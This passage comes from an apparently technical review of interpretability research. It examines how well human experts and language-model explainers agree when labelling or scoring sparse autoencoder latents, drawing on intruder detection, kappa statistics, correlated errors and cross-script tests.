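Kim and colleagues collected a few overlapping verdicts. Each of their three experts spent about two hours sorting latents from Gemma 2 9B with the DECODE interface, which shows a latent's activating examples next to the labels from three explainers. The table gives the number of latents each expert sorted by hand.

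| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept with no clear boundary | 26 | 16 | 14 |
| Well-explained | The labels capture the pattern in the examples | 41 | 40 | 61 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 2 | 3 | 2 |
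| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 16 | 20 | 25 |

The interface selected latents partly based on each expert's earlier answers, so the experts mostly saw different ones. Of the 233 latents sorted, 200 were sorted by only one expert, 20 by two and 13 by all three. Agreement between experts can therefore be measured on only 33 latents.

Kim and colleagues report kappas of 0.481 to 0.663 for the three pairs of experts. The published totals imply that the pairs shared 16, 18 and 25 latents. If the kappas come from these latents, as seems likely, each is uncertain by roughly 0.3 in either direction. The experts clearly agreed more often than they would by chance, but the kappas are too uncertain to tell which pair agreed best or whether the true figure is closer to 0.4 or 0.8.

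#### What pooling the experts improved

Kim and colleagues also compared the experts' verdicts with their reference set, using macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines precision (the share of latents placed in the category that belong there) with recall (the share of latents belonging there that were found). Macro-F1 is the plain average of these F1 scores over the five categories.

| Source of the verdicts | Macro-F1 |
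|---|---|
| Rules based on automatic scores | 0.36 |
| One expert, with a classifier filling the gaps | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts pooled, with a classifier filling the gaps | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |
| One expert, hand-sorted latents only | 0.60 to 0.65 |

Three experts appear much better than one, partly because pooling their work removed a classifier's mistakes. Each expert sorted fewer than half of the 233 latents by hand, and a classifier trained on that expert's answers sorted the rest poorly, with a macro-F1 of 0.23 to 0.29. After pooling, every latent in the reference set had at least one human verdict.

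In Kim and colleagues' study, replacing the classifier's verdicts with human ones produced a net gain of 158 correct verdicts, while majority voting among the experts produced a net gain of 9. The pooled score of 0.62 was also no better than each expert's own score on hand-sorted latents. The study therefore gives good evidence that human verdicts are more accurate than this classifier's, but very little evidence about whether a panel of experts is more accurate than a single expert.

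Macro-F1 also gives a lot of weight to a few latents. Only 16 of the 233 belong to missed syntax and 11 to missed context, yet these two categories make up two-fifths of the score. One of the paper's authors decided the reference categories, so the score of 0.60 to 0.65 is another measure of agreement between people, in this case between each expert and that author.

#### Well-explained or noisy?

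The experts disagreed mainly about whether a latent was well-explained (it has a clear pattern, which the labels describe) or noisy (it has no pattern to describe). This seems odd, because the two categories are near opposites.

The order of the questions helps explain the disagreement. The experts first decided whether the labels matched the examples. If they said no, they then looked for what the explainers had missed, and if they found nothing, the natural choice was noisy. Suppose 16 of a latent's 20 examples are about courts, four are about sport, and the label is "legal proceedings". Two experts could understand these examples the same way and still rate the latent differently. A lenient expert would accept the label and call the latent well-explained, while a strict one would reject the label because of the four exceptions, find no pattern that covers all 20, and call the latent noisy.

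Kappa counts this as a complete disagreement, and in practice it is one. Kim and colleagues suggest keeping well-explained latents for later work and filtering out noisy ones, so only one expert's catalogue would include this latent. Asking the experts how many of the 20 examples fit the label would avoid much of the problem. Both would answer 16, and each user of the catalogue could then choose a cut-off.

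The experts were also stricter than the automatic scores. They identified 67% to 87% of the latents marked as noisy in the reference set. The rules based on scores classified only 10% of these latents as noisy and 58% as well-explained. The rules did better on the well-explained latents, classifying 84% of them correctly, compared with 55% to 75% for the experts.

#### Reading the consensus first

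The interface also shows phrases shared by several explainers' labels. Two experts looked at the examples first, formed their own idea of the pattern and then compared it with these phrases. The other expert (P2 in the paper) read the phrases first.

For one latent, the shared phrase was "missing". P2 searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and decided the labels needed revision. Later, P2 noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to well-explained. P2 reversed two more verdicts in the same way. Kim and colleagues attribute all three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one sees, and recommend that interfaces show the examples before the consensus.

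The advice is sensible, although the evidence for it comes from only three latents and one person. P2 might have changed as many verdicts if they had read the examples first. It's also unclear which of P2's verdicts was biased. The phrase may have made P2 search too literally at first, or made P2 too willing to see "missing" in the examples later.

Anchoring could also affect the kappas, because people drawn to the same reading by a shared phrase will agree more often than they would have without it. All three experts could see the same labels, and even the two who started with the examples used the consensus when they were stuck. The same concern applies to the two researchers in Liu and colleagues' study, who also rated finished descriptions.

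### Do automatic scores match people's ratings?

The DECODE experts paid little attention to automatic scores. One ignored them, another said they had hardly influenced any decision, and P2 looked at them but never changed a verdict because of them.

Paulo and colleagues had people read a label next to a text and choose one of four ratings:

1. The label is unrelated to the text.
2. It is vaguely related.
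3. It is incomplete, but what it describes is present.
4. It describes the activation of the tokens.

The ratings covered 700 texts and 81 labels, with at least five texts for each label. The researchers averaged the ratings for each label and computed the rank correlation between these averages and five automatic scores.

| Automatic score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
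| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

The last two tests take less compute. Surprisal measures whether a label helps a language model predict the activating texts, and the embedding score measures whether the label's embedding is closer to activating texts than to other texts.

With 81 labels, the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and from about 0.43 to 0.72 for detection. Fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could therefore be due to chance, but its lead over the two scores that take less compute is probably not.

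Fuzzing may also have had an advantage because it resembles the rating task. The top rating is for labels that describe which tokens are active, and fuzzing tests that. Detection also tests whether a label rules out texts where the latent is inactive. The wording of the four options suggests that people judged labels against activating texts only. If so, a vague label such as "nouns in various contexts" could get high ratings.

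The correlations are also hard to judge because Paulo and colleagues don't report how well the raters agreed with each other. Noise in the ratings limits how high any correlation with them can be. If $R$ is the reliability of the averaged ratings, meaning the share of their variance that a second group of raters would reproduce, even a perfect score would correlate with them at only about $\sqrt{R}$. If $R$ were 0.5, the limit would be 0.71 and fuzzing's 0.69 would be almost as good as possible, but if $R$ were 0.9, the limit would be 0.95 and fuzzing would miss much of what people notice. Having two people rate the same 20 or 30 labels would have given a rough estimate of the reliability.

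### Several people labelling the same latents

All of these raters judged latents or existing labels. Comparing labels that several people wrote independently for the same latents would be more informative, but no published study appears to have done this.

Several studies come close to measuring how well people agree when they label the same latents. McCann analysed 722 hand-labelled latents, but each has only one human label. The raters in the Google DeepMind studies wrote explanations, but for different latents. The three people in *C²R* may have written labels when they repeated the language model's task, but the paper only compares their predictions with GPT-5-mini's and doesn't report how well the three agreed with each other.

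In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts judged the same 30 latents from SAEs for a medical search model. For each one, they read a machine-written label and one passage, then rated from 1 to 4 how likely the latent was to activate. Their average rating gave the correct answer for 27 of the 30 passages and had a correlation of 0.81 with the real activations. These were favourable cases, drawn from the 60 latents with the highest interpretability scores.

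An average can also be accurate when the individual experts disagree a good deal. If the ratings of any two experts correlate at $r$, the average of $n$ experts has a reliability of

$$R = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With five experts and a correlation of only 0.4, the reliability is 2 / 2.6 = 0.77. This shows that a group of experts can use these labels, but a single expert might do noticeably worse.

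Unless several people label the same latents independently, nobody knows how much disagreement between a person and an explainer is normal. If an explainer's label matches a person's for 60% of latents, the explainer might be missing a lot, or two people's labels might also match only 60% of the time.

An inexpensive experiment could test whether an explainer can stand in for a second human labeller. Three people would each label the same 100 latents from the same examples, without seeing a machine-written label. The explainer would get the same examples and the same instructions about length. Readers would then see one person's label for a latent and try to pick out another person's label for it from among the labels for its nearest neighbours. They would repeat the task using the explainer's labels to identify each person's. If readers match the explainer's labels to a person's about as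 often as they match two people's labels, the explainer can stand in for a second person. If they match two people's labels far more often, people are seeing something in the examples that the explainer misses.

Kim and colleagues took about eight hours to build their reference set of 233 latents, or roughly two minutes per latent. Writing a label takes longer than choosing a category, but even at five minutes each, one person could label 100 latents in little more than a working day. It would also help if each person relabelled 20 of the latents a few weeks later, because we can't expect people to agree with each other more closely than with their own earlier labels.

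McCann's 722 latents would be a convenient place to start, since each already has a label from a specialist and one new person could provide a second label. Using that sample would require some care because so many of its latents are labeled "plural nouns".

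## People and models doing the same task

In the last section's comparison, people's ratings of labels correlated with detection scores at only 0.59. The people and the scorer may have judged the labels differently, but they also did different tasks. The people rated how well a label described a text, while the scorer predicted which texts would activate the latent. If people and models do the same task with the same material, any gap must come from their judgement or from chance.

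### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, built a task that people and language models can both do. They adapted it from a 2009 test in which people picked out the word that didn't belong in a list. Their version, intruder detection, uses whole texts:

1. The researchers rank a latent's activating texts by strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles) and pick one group at random.
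2. They draw four texts of 32 tokens from that group and mark the tokens on which the latent is active.
3. They add an intruder, a text that activates other latents but not this one. They mark random tokens in it, using the average number of marks in the activating texts, rounded down.
4. The rater sees the five texts as a numbered list and picks the intruder.

For a latent that responds to units of measurement, the list might include "10 tons of wheat", "2000 kg of steel" and an intruder about walking a dog. A rater who guesses at random is right 20% of the time. Nobody writes or reads a label. The latent's score is the rater's accuracy, averaged over the deciles.

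The test covered 56 latents from four SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small open model. Paulo and Belrose were the human raters, answering 10 to 20 questions per latent, while five language models answered 100. Unlike the models, people remember earlier questions, so the researchers shuffled the latents to avoid long runs of the same one.

Humans were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Paulo and Belrose (2026) extended the test to 105 latents for the conference version, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, and human accuracy was almost the same, at 64%.

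The table shows how closely the raters' scores correlated across the original 56 latents.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Flash 2.0 | QwQ 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | | | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| QwQ 32B | | | | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | | | | | 0.58 |

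The four stronger models' scores correlate with each other at 0.85 to 0.91 and with the human's at 0.77 to 0.84. The lower correlations with the human could be noise, because the human scores rest on far fewer questions, or they could mean that the models resemble each other slightly more than they resemble the human. The published shares of easy and hard latents suggest that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 0.24. With 15 questions per latent, chance would then account for about a fifth of their variance, so even a model with exactly the same underlying accuracies would correlate with them at only about 0.88. After a rough correction for this noise, the human-model and model-model correlations both average about 0.9.

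Llama 3.1 8B did much worse, finding the intruder only 27% of the time. On the larger set of latents, its correlation with the human scores was 0.52, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for the other models. A small model evidently can't replace a human rater on this task, although a low score can also result from how the test is set up. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, ran intruder detection on a model that predicts protein structures, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the rater. On control questions with a known answer, Claude was right 17% of the time when they limited its output to 16 tokens and 97% of the time when they allowed 512.

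The human also found most latents more interpretable than the models did. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that the models aren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. However, the human raters had an advantage because they had designed the task and could learn a latent's pattern over 10 to 20 questions, even with the order shuffled. The correlations don't reflect the gap between human and model scores, since a correlation stays the same if one rater scores every latent 0.1 lower. Because of this gap, someone who keeps only latents that score above 80% would keep fewer with a model as the rater.

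### Two people and 40 latents

To see how well people agree with each other, two people answered three to five questions on each of 40 latents. Their scores correlated at 0.87. The 95% interval follows from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation $r$ into a quantity with a nearly constant standard error:

$$z = \operatorname{arctanh}(r), \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $z$ is 1.33 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{37} = 0.16$, so the interval for $z$ runs from 1.01 to 1.66. This converts to a correlation between 0.77 and 0.93, which is strong agreement even at the lower end. It is also better evidence than the expert kappas from Kim and colleagues' study, which were based on 16 to 25 shared latents.

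The interval accounts for which latents were sampled but not for which questions the raters were asked, and this could matter a lot. With four questions per latent, the only possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If these latents varied as much as the original 56, two equally good raters who answered different questions would correlate at only about 0.5. The correlation of 0.87 therefore suggests that both people answered the same questions, or that this set had unusually many very easy and very hard latents. If they answered the same questions, the correlation shows that people get the same questions right and wrong, but not that a latent would score similarly on new questions.

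It also leaves out differences between people. There were only two raters, and if both were authors, as in the main test, they knew the task far better than a newcomer would. Even so, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. Both correlations use the same 40 latents, so a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. How human-like a model appears may therefore depend on which human it is compared with.

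### Matching on 97% of predictions

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people do the explainer's job as well as the scorer's. For each of 30 latents, three annotators recruited at a university read the same 15 activating texts that the language model had read. They summarised the latent in at most 30 words, then used their own summary to predict which of 15 new texts would activate it. The study therefore compares predictions made from people's labels with those made from a machine's. The paper doesn't include the people's labels, so readers can't compare their wording with the model's.

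Each annotator made 450 predictions, and the published percentages convert into whole numbers of mismatches with GPT-5-mini.

| | Mismatches out of 450 | Match rate | Correlation of latents' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 10 | 97.8% | 0.74 |
| Annotator 2 | 15 | 96.7% | 0.63 |
| Annotator 3 | 11 | 97.6% | 0.86 |
| Average | 12 | 97.3% | 0.74 |

Jin and colleagues don't report how often the annotators disagreed with each other, but the mismatches with GPT-5-mini set an upper limit. Every prediction is a yes or a no, so when two annotators differ, one of them must also differ from GPT-5-mini. Annotators 2 and 3 had 15 and 11 mismatches, so they could have differed from each other on at most 26 predictions. Every pair of annotators must therefore have matched on at least 94% of predictions.

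#### Why the scores correlate less well

Texts that don't activate the latent inflate the 97.3% match rate, because raters can agree on them by mostly answering no, but they can't explain most of it. Jin and colleagues don't give the overall share of activating texts, but about five of the 15 texts in their sample question fit the label. They also used code from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, which by default mixes ten random texts with four that activate the latent. If a third of the texts were active, two raters whose answers were unrelated would match about 56% of the time, and a match rate of 97.3% would give a kappa of about 0.94.

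The correlation is lower mainly because the latents' scores hardly vary. A latent's score is the share of its 15 texts that the rater predicts correctly, and for most of the SAEs in the paper the average score is about 0.92, or roughly one mistake per latent. When a person and GPT-5-mini give different answers, one of them is right, so each mismatch changes the gap between their scores by 1/15, or 0.067. That can be as large as the difference in score between a typical latent and a good one.

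If two sets of scores have the same mean and the same standard deviation $s$, their correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{D}{2s^2}$$

where $D$ is the average squared difference between the two scores for a latent. Suppose annotator 1's ten mismatches fell on ten different latents. Then $D$ is (10/30) × 0.067² = 0.0015, and a correlation of 0.74 implies a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is less than one text in 15. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the same ten mismatches would give a correlation of 0.98.

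The benchmark's scoring method makes a narrow range of scores likely. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that the SAEBench score is plain accuracy over 14 texts. A scorer that predicts no activity anywhere would be right on about ten of them and score 0.71. Even a useless label can therefore score around 0.7, which leaves only the range above that to separate good labels from mediocre ones.

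Annotator 3 had one more mismatch than annotator 1 but a higher correlation (0.86 versus 0.74), perhaps because the mismatches fell on latents whose scores were further from the average. Chance could also explain the difference, since with 30 latents the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.52 to 0.87.

A dozen mismatches in 450 predictions can shift an average score by at most 0.027, so the match rate is reassuring for comparing the averages of two SAEs. The correlation is the relevant figure for choosing the best latents, and with a correlation of 0.74, a person and GPT-5-mini could still choose quite different ones.

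#### Easy texts

The high match rate doesn't show that the people and the explainer wrote equivalent labels, because most of the test texts were easy. In the sample question, the explainer's label describes words for round or circular shapes. Fourteen of the 15 texts either mention something round or have nothing to do with shape. The other mentions "the eleventh round" of a sports season. A person who wrote "the words round and circular" would expect the latent to fire on that text, while a person who wrote "round or circular shapes" would not. The two labels give the same prediction on the other 14 texts, so they would match on 93% of predictions even though they differ on whether the latent responds to a word or a meaning.

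*Less is Enough* (2026) has a similar limitation, because its annotators saw only latents that GPT-4o mini had already selected as relevant to a particular task. Two graduate-level annotators checked 100 of these latents per task, using the same presentation of the activating texts. Both confirmed 84% to 86% of the latents as relevant, and only about 5% were classed as unclear, a category that includes every disagreement between the two. These results support most of the model's selections, but they don't show how many relevant latents it missed.

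### Agreeing on a pattern without naming it

Intruder detection doesn't use labels, so two raters who get the same score agree that a latent has a recognisable pattern, but not necessarily on what the pattern is. For the latent that activates on "Hates" in film titles, raters might see four such titles and an unrelated text. One rater might look for third-person verbs and another for titles containing "Hates". Both would pick the right intruder, but labels based on these two patterns would give different predictions about whether the latent activates on "She signs the report".

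Paulo and Belrose deliberately left labels out. A test that uses labels also measures the explainer's skill, and its results depend on which examples the explainer sees, how the prompt marks the active tokens and how long the label may be. They also question the assumption that a latent is interpretable only if a short phrase can express its meaning. They think it is enough that a person can tell activating texts from others. This is a reasonable way to compare SAEs, since a poor explainer can't make a good latent look bad. But it doesn't test the labels, which matter most to someone using a catalogue of them.

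An embedding method that produces no labels agrees with human raters about as well as a language model does. Paulo and Belrose trained a small embedding model to place texts that activate the same latent close together, then scored each latent by how well its activating texts clustered. These scores correlated with human intruder scores at 0.78, compared with 0.75 for a language model doing intruder detection. The human scores correlated at only 0.48 with detection scores, which depend on a label. Evidently, a label can be poor at predicting which texts activate a latent even when the latent's pattern is clear, and good at it when the pattern is less obvious.

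#### What raters may be looking at

Two raters could also agree because both use the same superficial clue. Jedryszek and Crook compared Claude with a simple rule based only on which amino acids were marked. Over 5,640 questions about 141 latents, the rule found the intruder 36.3% of the time and Claude 34.3%. Claude was right at least half the time on 17 latents, and so was the rule on 16 of them. This isn't surprising, because Claude's prompt included an instruction to start from the identity of the amino acids, and a repeated amino acid is a real pattern. But Claude's success is little evidence that it noticed anything about the surrounding protein. In ordinary text, the equivalent would be a rater who checks only whether the marked words are the same.

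The marks alone may reveal the intruder. In the activating texts they fall where the latent fires, sometimes on several neighbouring tokens, while in the intruder they fall at random. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a similar clue in fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia. After reconstructing the marks, Chen applied a rule that answered yes whenever the middle token was marked, regardless of the label or the words. The rule reached an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over activating and inactive texts, while language models given the labels reached 0.838.

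Chen didn't test intruder detection, whose texts and marks follow different rules, so the same clue may not work there. Replacing every word with a blank would test whether people and models can still find the intruder. If they can, part of their agreement would come from the layout of the marks. The layout might also help explain why human intruder scores correlate more strongly with fuzzing (0.77) than with detection (0.48), since detection is the only one of the three tasks without marks.

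#### When the pattern is clear but the label is wrong

Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether labels were accurate, separately from whether latents had clear patterns. A separate call to Claude wrote a label for each latent, and they checked the label's claims against a database of known protein features. For the 17 latents that passed the intruder test, every claim about which amino acid the latent responds to was correct. Claims about context, such as whether the amino acid binds zinc, held up for only 11 of the 16 latents where they could check them. Another latent scored 42% on the intruder test, below the pass mark, but the evidence supported its label about zinc. A clear pattern therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate label and isn't strictly required for one, although a failed check sometimes means only that the data were too sparse.

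People's results also depend on the label when the task requires one. In a study by He and colleagues, people used labels to pick the activating text from a pair in which the wrong text was similar in meaning to the right one. They did much better with SAEExplainer's labels than with the default catalogue labels. Intruder detection doesn't use labels, so it would have given each latent the same score whichever explainer had labelled it.

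In a variant of the intruder task, all five texts activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. When four texts came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. Strong and weak examples of the same latent can therefore look noticeably different, so two explainers that see different parts of the range could reasonably write different labels, even for a latent that everyone finds interpretable.

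A small addition to intruder detection would measure both whether raters agree that a latent has a pattern and whether they agree on what it is. After choosing an intruder, each rater would write a few words on what the other four texts have in common. A third person could then use one rater's description to answer the other rater's questions, with intruders that resemble the activating texts. If accuracy stayed high, the two raters would have seen the same pattern. If it dropped to near chance (20%) on latents where both had found the intruder easily, they would have agreed that there was a pattern but not on what it was.

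## When explainers agree on a wrong label

Two raters who notice the same superficial clue can pick the same intruder, and two explainers can write the same wrong label for a similar reason. Explainers are more like two people who read about a robbery in the same newspaper than two witnesses who saw it separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right.

In a fair comparison, two explainers see the same activating examples, so if those examples cover only part of what activates the latent, both labels will miss the rest. The explainers were also trained on similar web text and probably pick out similar patterns. Their prompts can push them toward similar labels too. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, tell the explainer that it needn't mention uninformative examples. This makes labels readable, but any explainer that follows the instruction may leave out the exceptions.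 Adding a human rater doesn't always help, because raters who read the explainers' shared label first can be swayed by it.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose two explainers label the same 100 latents and each gets 80 right. Suppose also that whenever both are wrong about a latent, their labels match. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Overlap of errors | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Matching labels that are right |
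|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 32 | 4 | 64 of 68 (94%) |
| Partly shared | 72 | 16 | 12 | 72 of 84 (86%) |
| Identical | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 of 100 (80%) |

If two explainers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a label they agree on has a 94% chance of being right, counting any two wrong labels as a match. The true figure would be higher, because explainers that err independently will seldom choose the same wrong label. If they did so in a quarter of the cases where both were wrong, about 98% of matching labels would be right. If the explainers make identical errors, they agree on every latent, so their agreement doesn't make a label more likely to be right.

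Disagreement also becomes less useful as a warning when the explainers share more of their errors. The first explainer makes 20 mistakes in every row. The second disagrees on 16 of them when errors are independent, eight when they are partly shared and none when they are identical.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 2 to 7 percentage points after accounting for other factors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Stronger explainers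 might therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common. Some of this overlap could come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models would all be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is incorrect.

The overlap depends heavily on the pair of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. For four pairs of models on difficult science questions, the share ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. In the invented example, the share would be 0.11 if errors were independent and 0.43 if they were partly shared. The comparison is rough because the real models may not have been right 80% of the time.

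These studies used multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong answers, while a label can be wrong in many ways. No published study appears to have measured how often matching labels are wrong. Researchers could measure this by collecting latents that two explainers gave equivalent labels, then testing those labels against the latents' activations.

### One language in two scripts

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether latents with labels about meaning still fire when the same meaning appears in another form. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one script into the other without losing anything. Hindi and Urdu are also similar languages with different scripts, but *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), an earlier study of Serbian, points out that they differ in vocabulary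 too.

Karne used 300 sentences with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded each sentence, and native speakers checked the rewordings and corrected them where necessary. Karne studied Gemma 3 27B, whose latents had labels on Neuronpedia from two explainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

A latent qualified for the test on a given sentence if it fired on both the English original and the Russian rewording, which differ in language, script and wording. Another Claude model then removed latents whose labels described surface form instead of meaning. Karne ran the remaining latents on the other versions of the sentence and counted a miss each time one did not fire. The table gives the miss rates in percent for latents with Claude's labels.

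| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian Cyrillic almost five times as often as reworded English. They still largely followed the meaning, firing on 65% of the Cyrillic sentences but only about 4% of unrelated ones. The Cyrillic miss rate was 1.35 times the Latin one (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48), even though the two versions have the same words. Karne suggests that latents work less well on forms that were rare in the model's training text. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages, and most Serbian online is in Latin script. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but the study didn't vary the training text.

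The gap between English and Serbian is probably exaggerated, because the latents were selected for firing on English and Russian versions of the same sentence. Karne accepts this and treats the differences between languages as upper limits. The comparison of the two scripts doesn't have this problem. Both comparisons use only the last token of each sentence, so a latent that fired on a Serbian word mid-sentence but not on the last token would count as a miss.

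#### Did the two explainers agree?

With Gemini's labels, the ratio between the scripts at layer 53 was 1.36, almost the same as with Claude's. Karne takes this as a sign that the problem lies in the latents and not in either explainer, but two explainers would give similar ratios even if they often disagreed about individual latents. This is because the miss rate comes from the activations, while the labels only determine which latents count, and removing that filter barely changes the ratios.

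The published examples are better evidence of agreement. Claude and Gemini gave the same label to six of the 23 latents Karne lists, such as "diseases and conditions", and very similar labels to most of the others. Claude labelled one latent "Olympic athletes" and Gemini "Olympic athletes and comebacks". It fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne chose these examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often the explainers agreed overall.

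Karne also checked 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the latent's strongest examples in 55 cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 35 of the missed sentences. In the other 25, the latent had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain the concept. For example, one latent in the published list has the labels "historical events" and "negative historical events" but fired on a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital.

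In those 25 cases, the label correctly predicts that the latent will be inactive in Serbian but doesn't predict its activity in English and Russian. Many of the misses therefore reflect labels that misdescribe the trigger in every language, rather than labels that work only in English. Karne did this check alone and could see which script the latent had failed to respond to, so a second reader might divide the cases differently.

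### Wrong labels that probing exposed

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came across wrong labels while studying whether SAEs improve probes. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to answer a question about a text, such as whether a headline is clickbait. For each of 113 datasets with known answers, the researchers looked for the latent in a Gemma 2 9B SAE that best separated the two answers on its own, and GPT-4o labeled it.

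If a latent separates Italian items from others almost perfectly, its label should probably mention Italy. The researchers highlighted three labels that didn't fit the task. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

| Question | AUC | GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the country Italy? | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Is the country the United Kingdom? | 0.978 | Information related to professional roles, locations, and organizations |
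| Is the headline clickbait? | 0.967 | Mentions of specific events, activities, or items in particular locations or settings |

Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the first latent does respond to Italian concepts. They don't explain how GPT-4o arrived at its label, but it may have seen lists of authors with Italian names. A second explainer given the same lists could easily have made the same mistake.

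Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the clickbait latent a second label, about places, attractions and experiences, particularly in travel and tourism. Both explainers focused on places, and neither mentioned clickbait. This doesn't necessarily mean the labels are wrong, because a probe can also use a latent that fires on the "no" items. For example, the best latent for identifying male historical figures has a label about women. If the clickbait latent fires on ordinary news headlines, which often report an event in a particular place, both labels could be roughly right.

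The clearest case of shared error is a latent that Claude labelled as mentions of living rooms or parlors. GPT-4o gave almost the same label. The latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation. It didn't fire on the French one at all. If the explainers saw only English examples, they couldn't have discovered this limit, and adding more explainers wouldn't have helped.

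Probing can also raise false alarms. The latent that best identifies headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, with an AUC of 0.78, has a label about strings of numbers. That label may be accurate, because the probe could be relying on an incidental difference between the headlines. In another dataset, the researchers found that a latent useful for detecting AI-written text fired mainly on punctuation, and that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. GPT-4o had labelled this latent as statistical data and measurements. A surprising probe result is therefore a reason to check where the latent fires before concluding that the label is wrong.

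### Latents that are easier to describe by their output

Some latents affect the model's output in a way that is hard to infer from the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a "reputation" latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write about reputation but responds to text with no simple pattern. It fires where words about reputation are likely to come next, so a full description of where it fires would have to explain how the model predicts those words. Its detection score was only 0.6, not far above chance. Two explainers reading the activating texts might agree on a topic that many of the texts share, and both would miss what the latent does.

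A label that accurately describes a latent's inputs can also be incomplete. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance. Strengthening it made the model write about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Explainers that read only the activating texts could all agree on business competition and not mention war.

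Gur-Arieh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to label latents from the texts that activate them and, separately, from the words they promote. Labels based on activating texts were generally better at predicting what activates the latent, while labels based on promoted words were better at predicting what the model writes when the latent is strengthened. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. For Gemma 2, combining both kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. The explainer stayed the same, so this improvement came from the additional evidence.

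Agreement on a wrong label matters most to people who choose latents by their labels to steer a model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent an input score, for how well the words it promotes match its input, and an output score, for its effect on the model's output. Latents with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept.

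### Checks that don't rely on agreement

The most direct check is to write new texts that fit the label and see whether the latent fires, as He and colleagues did with the "Hates" latent and Han and colleagues do in SAGE. This exposes labels that are wrong or too broad, but not ones that are too narrow. A wrong label can also pass by luck. If the Italy latent is wrongly labeled as being about researchers, it will still fire when a language model writes about researchers and happens to give them Italian names.

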